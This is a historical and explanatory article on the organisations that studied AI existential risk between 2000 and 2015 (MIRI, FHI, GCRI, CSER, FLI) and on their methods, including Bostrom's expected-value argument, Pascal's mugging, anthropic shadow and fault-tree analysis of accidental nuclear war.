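# Early organisations working on AI existential risk, friendly AI and decision theory, 2000 to 2015

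## The groups, their origins and the basic ideas

Between about 2000 and 2015, a few small organisations in the United States and Britain made the possible dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence a subject of research. The oldest was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American charity that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, opened in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) followed in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts in 2014.

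All five groups worked on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Their founders had different backgrounds. The Singularity Institute, the only group that focused mainly on AI from the start, grew out of a young autodidact's plan to build a superhuman AI. FHI's founder was a philosopher, GCRI's founders were risk analysts, and one of CSER's founders was a former president of the Royal Society.

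### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A program that forecasts rain better than any meteorologist is not AGI if it cannot also draft a contract or learn a new board game. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Many people in these groups expected AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good had described that possibility in 1965.

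An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions according to which outcomes it prefers. A utility function expresses those preferences as numbers, one for each outcome. Take a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to this person, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 8, and getting soaked is worth 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it yields 8 whatever the weather, so the person takes it. At a 10% chance of rain, leaving it at home comes to 9 and the decision flips. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is

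EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the number that the utility function gives to it.

The formula does not restrict the utilities a person assigns to outcomes. Someone who assigns 10 to getting soaked has a utility function as good as anyone else's, and it is rational for them to leave the umbrella at home. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret P(*o* | *a*), and several people in these groups took part in that debate.

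### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Participants wrote most of this history. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, warned in the preamble to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it would "not be unbiased, nor complete". The same caution applies to what MIRI and CSER have published about themselves. Tom Ough, an outside journalist, wrote *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter on FHI, but he relied heavily on interviews with Sandberg and FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom. Tax filings and notices from the time are a better guide where they exist, and they sometimes differ from the later accounts.

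Several of the central figures first met in the 1990s on a busy mailing list run by the Extropians, whom Maxwell Tabarrok describes in *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023) as techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.) *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the computer engineer Wei Dai, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself. A teenager with no degree could argue there with professors, and later work that came out of the list also involved both amateurs and academics.

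According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999, and the first message on another of his lists, SL4, dates from February 2000. By then he had also published a design sketch titled "Coding a Transhuman AI". On 27 July 2000, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

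In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had argued since its founding that self-improving AI was an existential risk. MIRI now says that the founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognised the problem of aligning such a system with human values at some point between 2000 and 2003. The early documents fit this later account better. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it announced its tax-exempt status through the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit. That notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the long-term purpose as to "directly implement the Singularity" through a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the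 first transhuman intelligence. The institute began developing Flare, a programming language for AI work, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

The word "Friendly" shows that the founders had thought about what goals such a machine might have. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that even after he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he did not emotionally believe that the project could fail. In late 2002 he asked what the AI proposals he had made in 1997 would actually have done, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He thought that the right course was to stop and admit "I don't know how to do this yet", and that this admission made a person lose a good deal of status among people who wanted to build AGI.

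This is a founder's recollection of a private change of mind, written six years later for readers he was teaching to change their own minds. The broad direction is still credible, because the institute did stop trying to write the code. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected under the 2008 post that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful group would finish second. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the destination was good.

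The institute never entirely dropped the aim of building AI from its official documents. Its mission became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" in 2007, and from 2010 it also covered fostering a research community and improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology in general. The institute had hired its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

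### Oxford

Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford by 2003. There he learned that James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future. According to FHI legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and Martin died in 2013, so the story remains unconfirmed. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which funded FHI for an initial three years.

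The institute said on its first website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Little of its early work was about AI. The first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics of enhancing human cognition. The institute had three salaried researchers besides the director and no secure income, so the staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg admits that some of this research served mainly to bring in money.

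FHI's early work on catastrophe brought it into contact with the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and contributed to the book of the same name that Bostrom co-edited. FHI worked mostly on subjects other than AI for roughly its first five years, though many people now associate it with AI risk. It turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

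### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

The blog Overcoming Bias, started in November 2006, brought the two circles together in public. Accounts of who started it differ. Sandberg describes it as FHI outreach, a group blog that later became Hanson's personal one. Timelines Wiki credits Hanson in its dated entry and Yudkowsky in its summary of the period. An FHI web page archived in July 2007 supports Sandberg's account, and Hanson was an FHI research associate, so most likely Hanson ran the blog with FHI's backing and Yudkowsky became its most prolific guest. Yudkowsky wrote there about how people fool themselves, what counts as evidence and what it means to change one's mind, with AI as a special case. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated at length on the blog how suddenly superintelligence might arrive.

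In February 2009, Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new community blog where other people could also publish. The site hosted the Sequences, the long series of essays he completed that April. The Singularity Institute had a practical reason for this writing about rationality. A commenter on Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a supporter's guide to the organisations, explained that essays about advanced technology had not attracted enough people able to think about the future "in non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky therefore set out to build a community around good thinking first and return to AI afterwards.

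LessWrong helped the Singularity Institute recruit people. Many of the visitors who came through the institute's fellowship programme, begun in 2009, had first heard of the institute on the site. Some of the site's amateurs also did original work. By the end of 2012 the institute had compiled over 50 examples of new research from LessWrong, including Wei Dai's posts on his own decision theory. In the newsletter that reported this, the institute also announced a new research associate, Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna who had written on LessWrong about logical uncertainty (roughly, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted).

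Fox thought the rationality work had been a distraction as a strategy against AI risk, however well it recruited. After the exchange in the comments, he conceded that it had brought in good people much more effectively than he had assumed. He did not discuss another drawback, which is that much of the period's most original thinking on these subjects is in blog posts and comment threads, outside peer review, and uses a vocabulary that academic philosophers and computer scientists had to learn before they could criticise the ideas.

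### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

By 2012 the Singularity Institute was running a conference, supporting a website, teaching rationality and doing some research. It had launched the conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil at Stanford University in May 2006. The summit was good publicity, but Fox complained that speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and that even the institute's own people strayed from the subject. Part of the trouble was that Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, while Kurzweil used it for the accelerating pace of technology in general. Kurzweil had also been the driving force behind a separate Singularity University, founded in 2008 to teach people about emerging technologies, which added to the confusion. He had sat on the Singularity Institute's board for some years, but according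 to a commenter who had read the minutes, a miscommunication meant that he did not know it for most of that time.

The institute shed these activities within about a year. In the spring of 2012 it announced the formal establishment of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which would take over the training, and by December CFAR was a separate organisation. On 6 December Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name as part of the deal. Fox describes the deal as a sale of the whole "Singularity" brand, while the institute mentioned only a wish to reduce brand confusion. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

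Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, told supporters in the same newsletter that 12 years of movement-building had been "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". As a trial, four people had just spent a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. They estimated that the result was worth one to three papers.

The new name followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and that a very general name was safer because an organisation's activities can change. It cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as models. Fox liked the name but thought it would suit any AI research group, including one trying to build AGI quickly.

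MIRI had narrowed its day-to-day work, but it said that its mission had not changed, and it kept open the possibility of one day building a smarter-than-human AI itself. The official version of the mission it adopted that year lists research, raising awareness and giving advice, and then a fourth task: "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". In *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, slides from about the time FLI was founded, FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna described MIRI as focused on building a provably safe AGI.

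### GCRI, CSER and FLI

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011, after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk. GCRI calls itself a nonpartisan think tank that connects scholarship with professional practice in government and industry. Its small staff worked from several American cities. Its interests were far from MIRI's. Krakovna's slides give the examples of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and what would happen if a disaster interrupted a programme to cool the planet artificially. GCRI's name caused some confusion because others used "global catastrophic risk" for disasters that humanity would survive. Baum (2015) explained that GCRI concentrated on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which comes close to "existential risk".

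According to CSER (2021), the centre began in the back of a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to create Skype, began discussing catastrophic risk. They brought in the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a book on civilisation's chances of surviving the century. Cambridge announced the project in November 2012 in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, when the three founders were still only proposing a centre. The press picked up the story at once, and CNET's headline began "Killer robots?"

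After the announcement, CSER had no physical centre and no long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who became CSER's acting manager, explained this in 2013 in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Price had approached FHI about joint funding after the announcement, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. While they waited, a seed donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and an existing Cambridge research centre for the humanities and social sciences housed the project. Even well-informed supporters had not realised how little was in place. Fox, on learning that CSER still had no funding, replied, "From all the noise, I thought that CSER was going strong." The gap between the announcement and a working centre also explains why sources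 disagree about when CSER was founded. The usual date is 2012, the year of the announcement, but Fox put the founding in early 2013, and CSER celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2021, counting from the taxi ride.

FLI was the last of these groups to be founded. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014 and names five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna, and Tallinn again. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May, the month of its launch event at MIT, where the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel that included a Nobel laureate in physics. Volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna coordinating. Her slides show that the founders had surveyed the existing groups to look for a gap. They wanted a hub on the American East Coast, near Harvard and MIT, that would do research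 and advocacy and organise conferences. FLI's first mission statement, which CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reprinted, included "developing optimistic visions of the future", a phrase the Singularity Institute's later researchers would have been unlikely to use.

| Group | Founded | Place | Founders | Legal form | Main question | Typical output |
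|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute / MIRI | 2000 | Atlanta area; San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | US charity | How could a self-improving AI keep goals that are good for people? | Essays and blog posts; later mainly mathematical papers |
| FHI | 2005 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Research institute within the university | What are humanity's long-term prospects, and what threatens them? | Philosophy papers, technical reports, books |
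| GCRI | 2011 | Several US cities | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | US non-profit think tank | Which measures best reduce the risk of global catastrophe? | Risk analyses, policy papers |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge, UK | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Research centre within the university | Which technologies could endanger the species? | Lectures, workshops, links between experts in different fields |
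| FLI | 2014 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Victoria Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | US non-profit | How can people steer powerful technologies towards good uses? | Conferences, open letters, grants from 2015 |

### Groups at the edges

Some people in the same circles had rather different aims. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI, became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. In 2008 the institute helped him start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that remained central to his work there until 2010. The institute supported this programming even though its founder had sworn off writing code. AGI developers also had their own conference series, which met in Oxford in December 2012 alongside an FHI conference on the effects of AGI.

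Mainstream AI researchers examined the question on their own initiative once in this period. In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on long-term AI futures. Most panelists doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming, but they wanted more research on keeping complex AI systems understandable and reliable.

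Two smaller groups appeared near the end of the period. People from the effective altruism movement in Switzerland set up the Foundational Research Institute in 2013. It studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the far future, so its concerns included some outcomes that humanity would survive. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It collected historical evidence on how quickly technologies improve, so that forecasts about AI would be better supported by evidence.

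## Existential risk as a subject of research

The five groups took the term "existential risk" from a single article, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. Under this scheme, a recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. For Bostrom, this last category meant a risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

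*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) refined this definition. Extinction counts only if it is premature, so humanity would not suffer an existential catastrophe by dying out with the last stars after billions of good years. The lost potential must be for desirable development, so applying the definition sometimes requires judging which futures are worth having. "Humanity" covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth. It would not in itself be a catastrophe if people changed themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out such changes might be one.

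Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has nearly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
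| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile extraterrestrials conquer it |

Global catastrophic risk is a broader term than existential risk. Baum and Barrett's *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* defines it in general terms as the risk of significant harm to global human civilisation.

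A plague that killed 90% of the seven billion people alive in the early 2010s would leave 700 million, roughly the world's population in the eighteenth century. It would be the worst disaster in history, but existential only if the survivors never rebuilt. Bostrom thought that even a completely collapsed civilisation would probably recover, so anyone who calls the plague existential has to explain what would prevent recovery. One possible obstacle, which he had raised in 2002, is that earlier generations have already used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals.

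A permanent world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed far fewer people than the plague. In 2002, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims, because humanity could eventually recover. If the regime had surveillance and mind-control technology that made it impossible to overthrow, humanity could not recover and would lose its potential.

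### The argument for giving it priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the war that kills everyone would prevent people from living during that time.

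Bostrom turned this thought into an argument in an article called "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and developed it in the 2013 paper. It needs these premises:

1. Lives usually have positive value, and the values add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. A life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person already exists.
3. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present.
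4. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of that value.
5. People today can make such a catastrophe less likely.
6. When the results of an action are uncertain, its expected value is the right measure of its worth.

Bostrom presented the first two as simplifying assumptions and did not defend them. For the size of the future he gave a deliberately low estimate. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life. At about 100 years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that someone reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

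10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. On these premises, a change in risk too small for anyone to measure is worth more than almost any ordinary good deed.

Bostrom also used a much larger figure of 10⁵² lives, which assumes that most future minds will run on computers. He gave it a 1% chance of being correct and estimated the value of reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. His answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error would not change his conclusion, which helps to explain why some readers distrust arguments with numbers of this size.

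In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom had used the same reasoning to argue that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should accept a very long delay in settling space for a small gain in safety. Each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported enormous numbers of lives. But if the good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, and adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it would produce the same expected loss.

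Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action can remove existential risk completely, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would recommend the action that is best if extinction is coming anyway.

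### Objections to the argument

Some philosophers reject the premise that possible people count as much as actual ones. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would count as saving 70 lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 7 billion) instead of a hundred million. This view removes the reason to put tiny reductions in risk above everything else, but it leaves a strong case for work on any large risk, since a 10% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to 700 million expected deaths.

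It can also reverse the advice about speed. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include the people alive now, even a smooth transition to a far better world eighty years later could count as an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died by then. In 2013 he offered reasons to prevent extinction that do not require counting future lives. One came from the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Such reasons make extinction a serious wrong but do not determine how much of other goods to give up to prevent it.

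In a recorded conversation, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that the line between catastrophic and existential risks was sharp enough to guide anyone's work (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment that was flat for most of history and then rose steeply. He said nobody understands well why the rise began, so any unprecedented global disaster might end it for good. He also drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, in which global catastrophe filled most of the circle and extinction a thin slice. He thought it "a little bit silly" to make a huge distinction between disasters one can imagine killing everyone and those one can't.

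Yudkowsky replied that if the whole future has a value of one, an event with a 90% chance of preventing it is 90 times as bad as an event with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but did not think anyone could estimate such probabilities precisely enough to use it. Yudkowsky accepted the pie charts, and he partly agreed that the distinction was not the important one for bioterrorism and climate change. They disagreed mainly about how the future would unfold. Yudkowsky expected both the main dangers and the route to a great future to involve something unlike anything in the present world, such as self-improving AI. Karnofsky put more trust in general progress, and in people who do good without a detailed plan for the far future. On Karnofsky's view, protecting civilisation from large disasters of every kind is a sensible way to protect the long-term future, whereas on Yudkowsky's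 view much of that work misses the main dangers.

Karnofsky also pointed out that "Astronomical Waste" concludes that existential risk should be the priority without accounting for how many people already work on it. Yudkowsky agreed that this could not be right, because at some level of funding the next donation would do more good elsewhere.

Using expected value causes problems when the numbers get very large. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for their wallet and promises to save 10³⁰ lives by magic in return. If the passer-by gives the promise a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the expected benefit is ten billion lives, so handing over the wallet maximises expected value. Yudkowsky described a case like this on Overcoming Bias in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. It seems that anyone who names a large enough number can exploit an agent who follows the formula. Bostrom acknowledged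 in a note that the problem of extremely small chances was unresolved, and set it aside.

Defenders usually reply that the risks are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this reply about AI. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%, though he admitted that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. In an informal poll of experts on various catastrophes, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The reply works for a government or for humanity as a whole, which might reduce the risk by whole percentage points. It works less well for an individual donor, whose effect on the risk could be as small as the 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's example.

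In the conversation that Muehlhauser and colleagues recorded, Karnofsky complained that when people in the community had no idea whether something would happen, they concluded that they must give it at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. Yudkowsky agreed that this was bad reasoning and gave the example of claiming that, because physicists' models might be wrong, one must assume some minimum probability that a particle collider will destroy the world. FHI researchers had published a careful argument similar to this one.

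### When a risk analysis may itself be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument, with ¬*A* meaning that the argument is flawed. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

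The report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), which is 10⁻⁹. Suppose that one in a thousand arguments that look this good contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The formula gives

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

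Ord and colleagues supported the assumed error rate with an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also collected examples of failure at each stage of an analysis. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an inadequate theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

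Their main example was particle physics. Physicists had calculated that an American collider, the RHIC, had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance per year of producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps. Even with only a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, it would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the calculated risk. The RHIC had been running for five years when Bostrom and Max Tegmark found a flaw in the safety argument. They corrected it, and the estimated risk was still tiny.

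A later analysis of the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, combined several independent arguments so that if one failed, the others would still offer protection. Ord and colleagues praised this method but did not think it settled the matter. They set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for such confidence and called for further work by people from several disciplines. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the CERN analysis, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an FHI conference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the FHI argument to explain why a court should not take such a number at face value.

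Nobody disputes the formula, which follows from the axioms of probability. But Ord and colleagues conceded that P(*X* | ¬*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, was the hardest quantity to estimate. A flaw in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and if that chance were also one in a billion, there would be no correction. They also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that is harmless either. They argued that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Their method is therefore most useful where someone has at least proposed a mechanism, and it works better as a reason to seek a second, independent analysis than as a way to calculate the true risk.

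### What survivors can learn from the past

Physicists had argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom found a form of survivorship bias in this argument, since observers could only ever find that their own planet had survived.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied this thought to natural disasters. Suppose a thousand Earth-like planets each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption while intelligent life evolves, and the evolving species survives such an eruption only 10% of the time. Eruptions strike 500 planets, and 50 of those species survive. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, 550 planets have observers, and only 50 of them, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who relied on this frequency would underestimate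 the real 50% chance by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the factor. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record deserves no confidence at all if nobody could survive the event.

They expected the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, wherever those estimates rest mainly on traces found on Earth. They saw a possible sign of it in the crater record, which lacks large, recent craters, with the 65-million-year-old Chicxulub crater as the one clear exception. But the same gap would appear if large impacts were simply rare. Telescope surveys avoid the problem because they count the asteroids that could hit the Earth in future, and this count does not depend on who survived earlier impacts.

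Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejected the whole correction. Thomas accepted that among planets with survivors, the record shows too few disasters. But survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare, and Thomas argued that the two effects cancel. In an example using the numbers above, survivors who find no eruption in their past compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 50% with a rival hypothesis that it is 10%.

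| | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the species survives | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Probability of a clean record, given survival | 0.909 | 0.989 |
| Probability of both together | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Someone who takes survival for granted and looks only at the middle row will think they can learn almost nothing from a clean record. Someone who also counts survival as evidence uses the bottom row, where the figures are the same as those for an outsider who watched one planet and saw no eruption. Thomas compared the survivors to a person who flips a coin many times and infers its bias from the results.

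The dispute is therefore about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas's case that they may is strong, since on the standard account of probability people should use all the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural extinction risks are low. Bostrom thought these risks were low anyway, based on scientific models as well as the record, and this was one reason he thought the main dangers come from new technology.

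### How FHI, CSER and GCRI worked

These papers are typical of FHI. According to Sandberg, Bostrom described its research agenda in 2006 as "opportunistic", meaning that the staff chose questions where analysis could make progress and new insight would help humanity most. They tried to show that a neglected topic was worth studying and then hand it over to others. *Probing the Improbable* is a good example of this approach because it needed no new data and applies to any report that gives a very low probability for a very large disaster.

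Krakovna listed CSER's research areas as synthetic biology, AI, nanotechnology, global warming, and systemic risks in fragile networks. CSER's founders wanted to work with leading specialists in each field and to connect people in universities with people in industry. This approach was useful for risks from biology, where philosophers were unlikely to know what a laboratory could do. It also took time to set up, and CSER didn't hold its first public lecture until 26 February 2014.

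GCRI borrowed its methods from professional risk analysis, particularly the fault tree. To build one, an analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through the events and conditions that could lead to it. Where several conditions must all hold, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds such a tree for a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. GCRI's *New Paper* gives the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 as an example of how close such a war has come.

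Barrett and colleagues combined the tree with a Poisson process, a model of events that occur at random but at a steady average rate. In an invented example, if a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years on average, and leaders respond to one in a hundred by launching missiles, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 wars a year. The chance of at least one war in 50 years is then 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%. Halving the chance that leaders launch after a false alarm would reduce this to about 2.5%.

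Analysts can use a model like this to compare practical measures, which they could not do with FHI's general arguments. According to GCRI's summary, the study found two options that reduced the risk of accidental war. One was for both countries to lower their alert level part of the time, so that they would be less likely to mistake an ambiguous event for an attack. GCRI did not recommend either option, because a measure that makes accidental war less likely could make deliberate war more likely. It studied such trade-offs in their own right. Another of its examples was nuclear power, which can reduce global warming but raise the risk of nuclear war.

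Both approaches had weaknesses. A fault tree omits any route to disaster that the analysts did not think of, an error Ord and colleagues warned about. The inputs are also hard to obtain for events that have never happened. In *Risk & Decision Analysis*, GCRI takes a middle position between people who would quantify everything and people who would quantify nothing so uncertain. Bostrom feared that new money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, at the expense of more important ones such as machine superintelligence. But a defence ministry cannot use a theory of existential risk to decide what to change. RAND, an American policy research organisation, later applied simple fault trees to the same nuclear question and observed that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

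FHI and GCRI sometimes combined their methods. FHI's Stuart Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, his report with Pamlin, and GCRI's Baum helped develop the method for selecting them.

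## How soon superintelligence might come, how fast, and in what kind of race

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the argument for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

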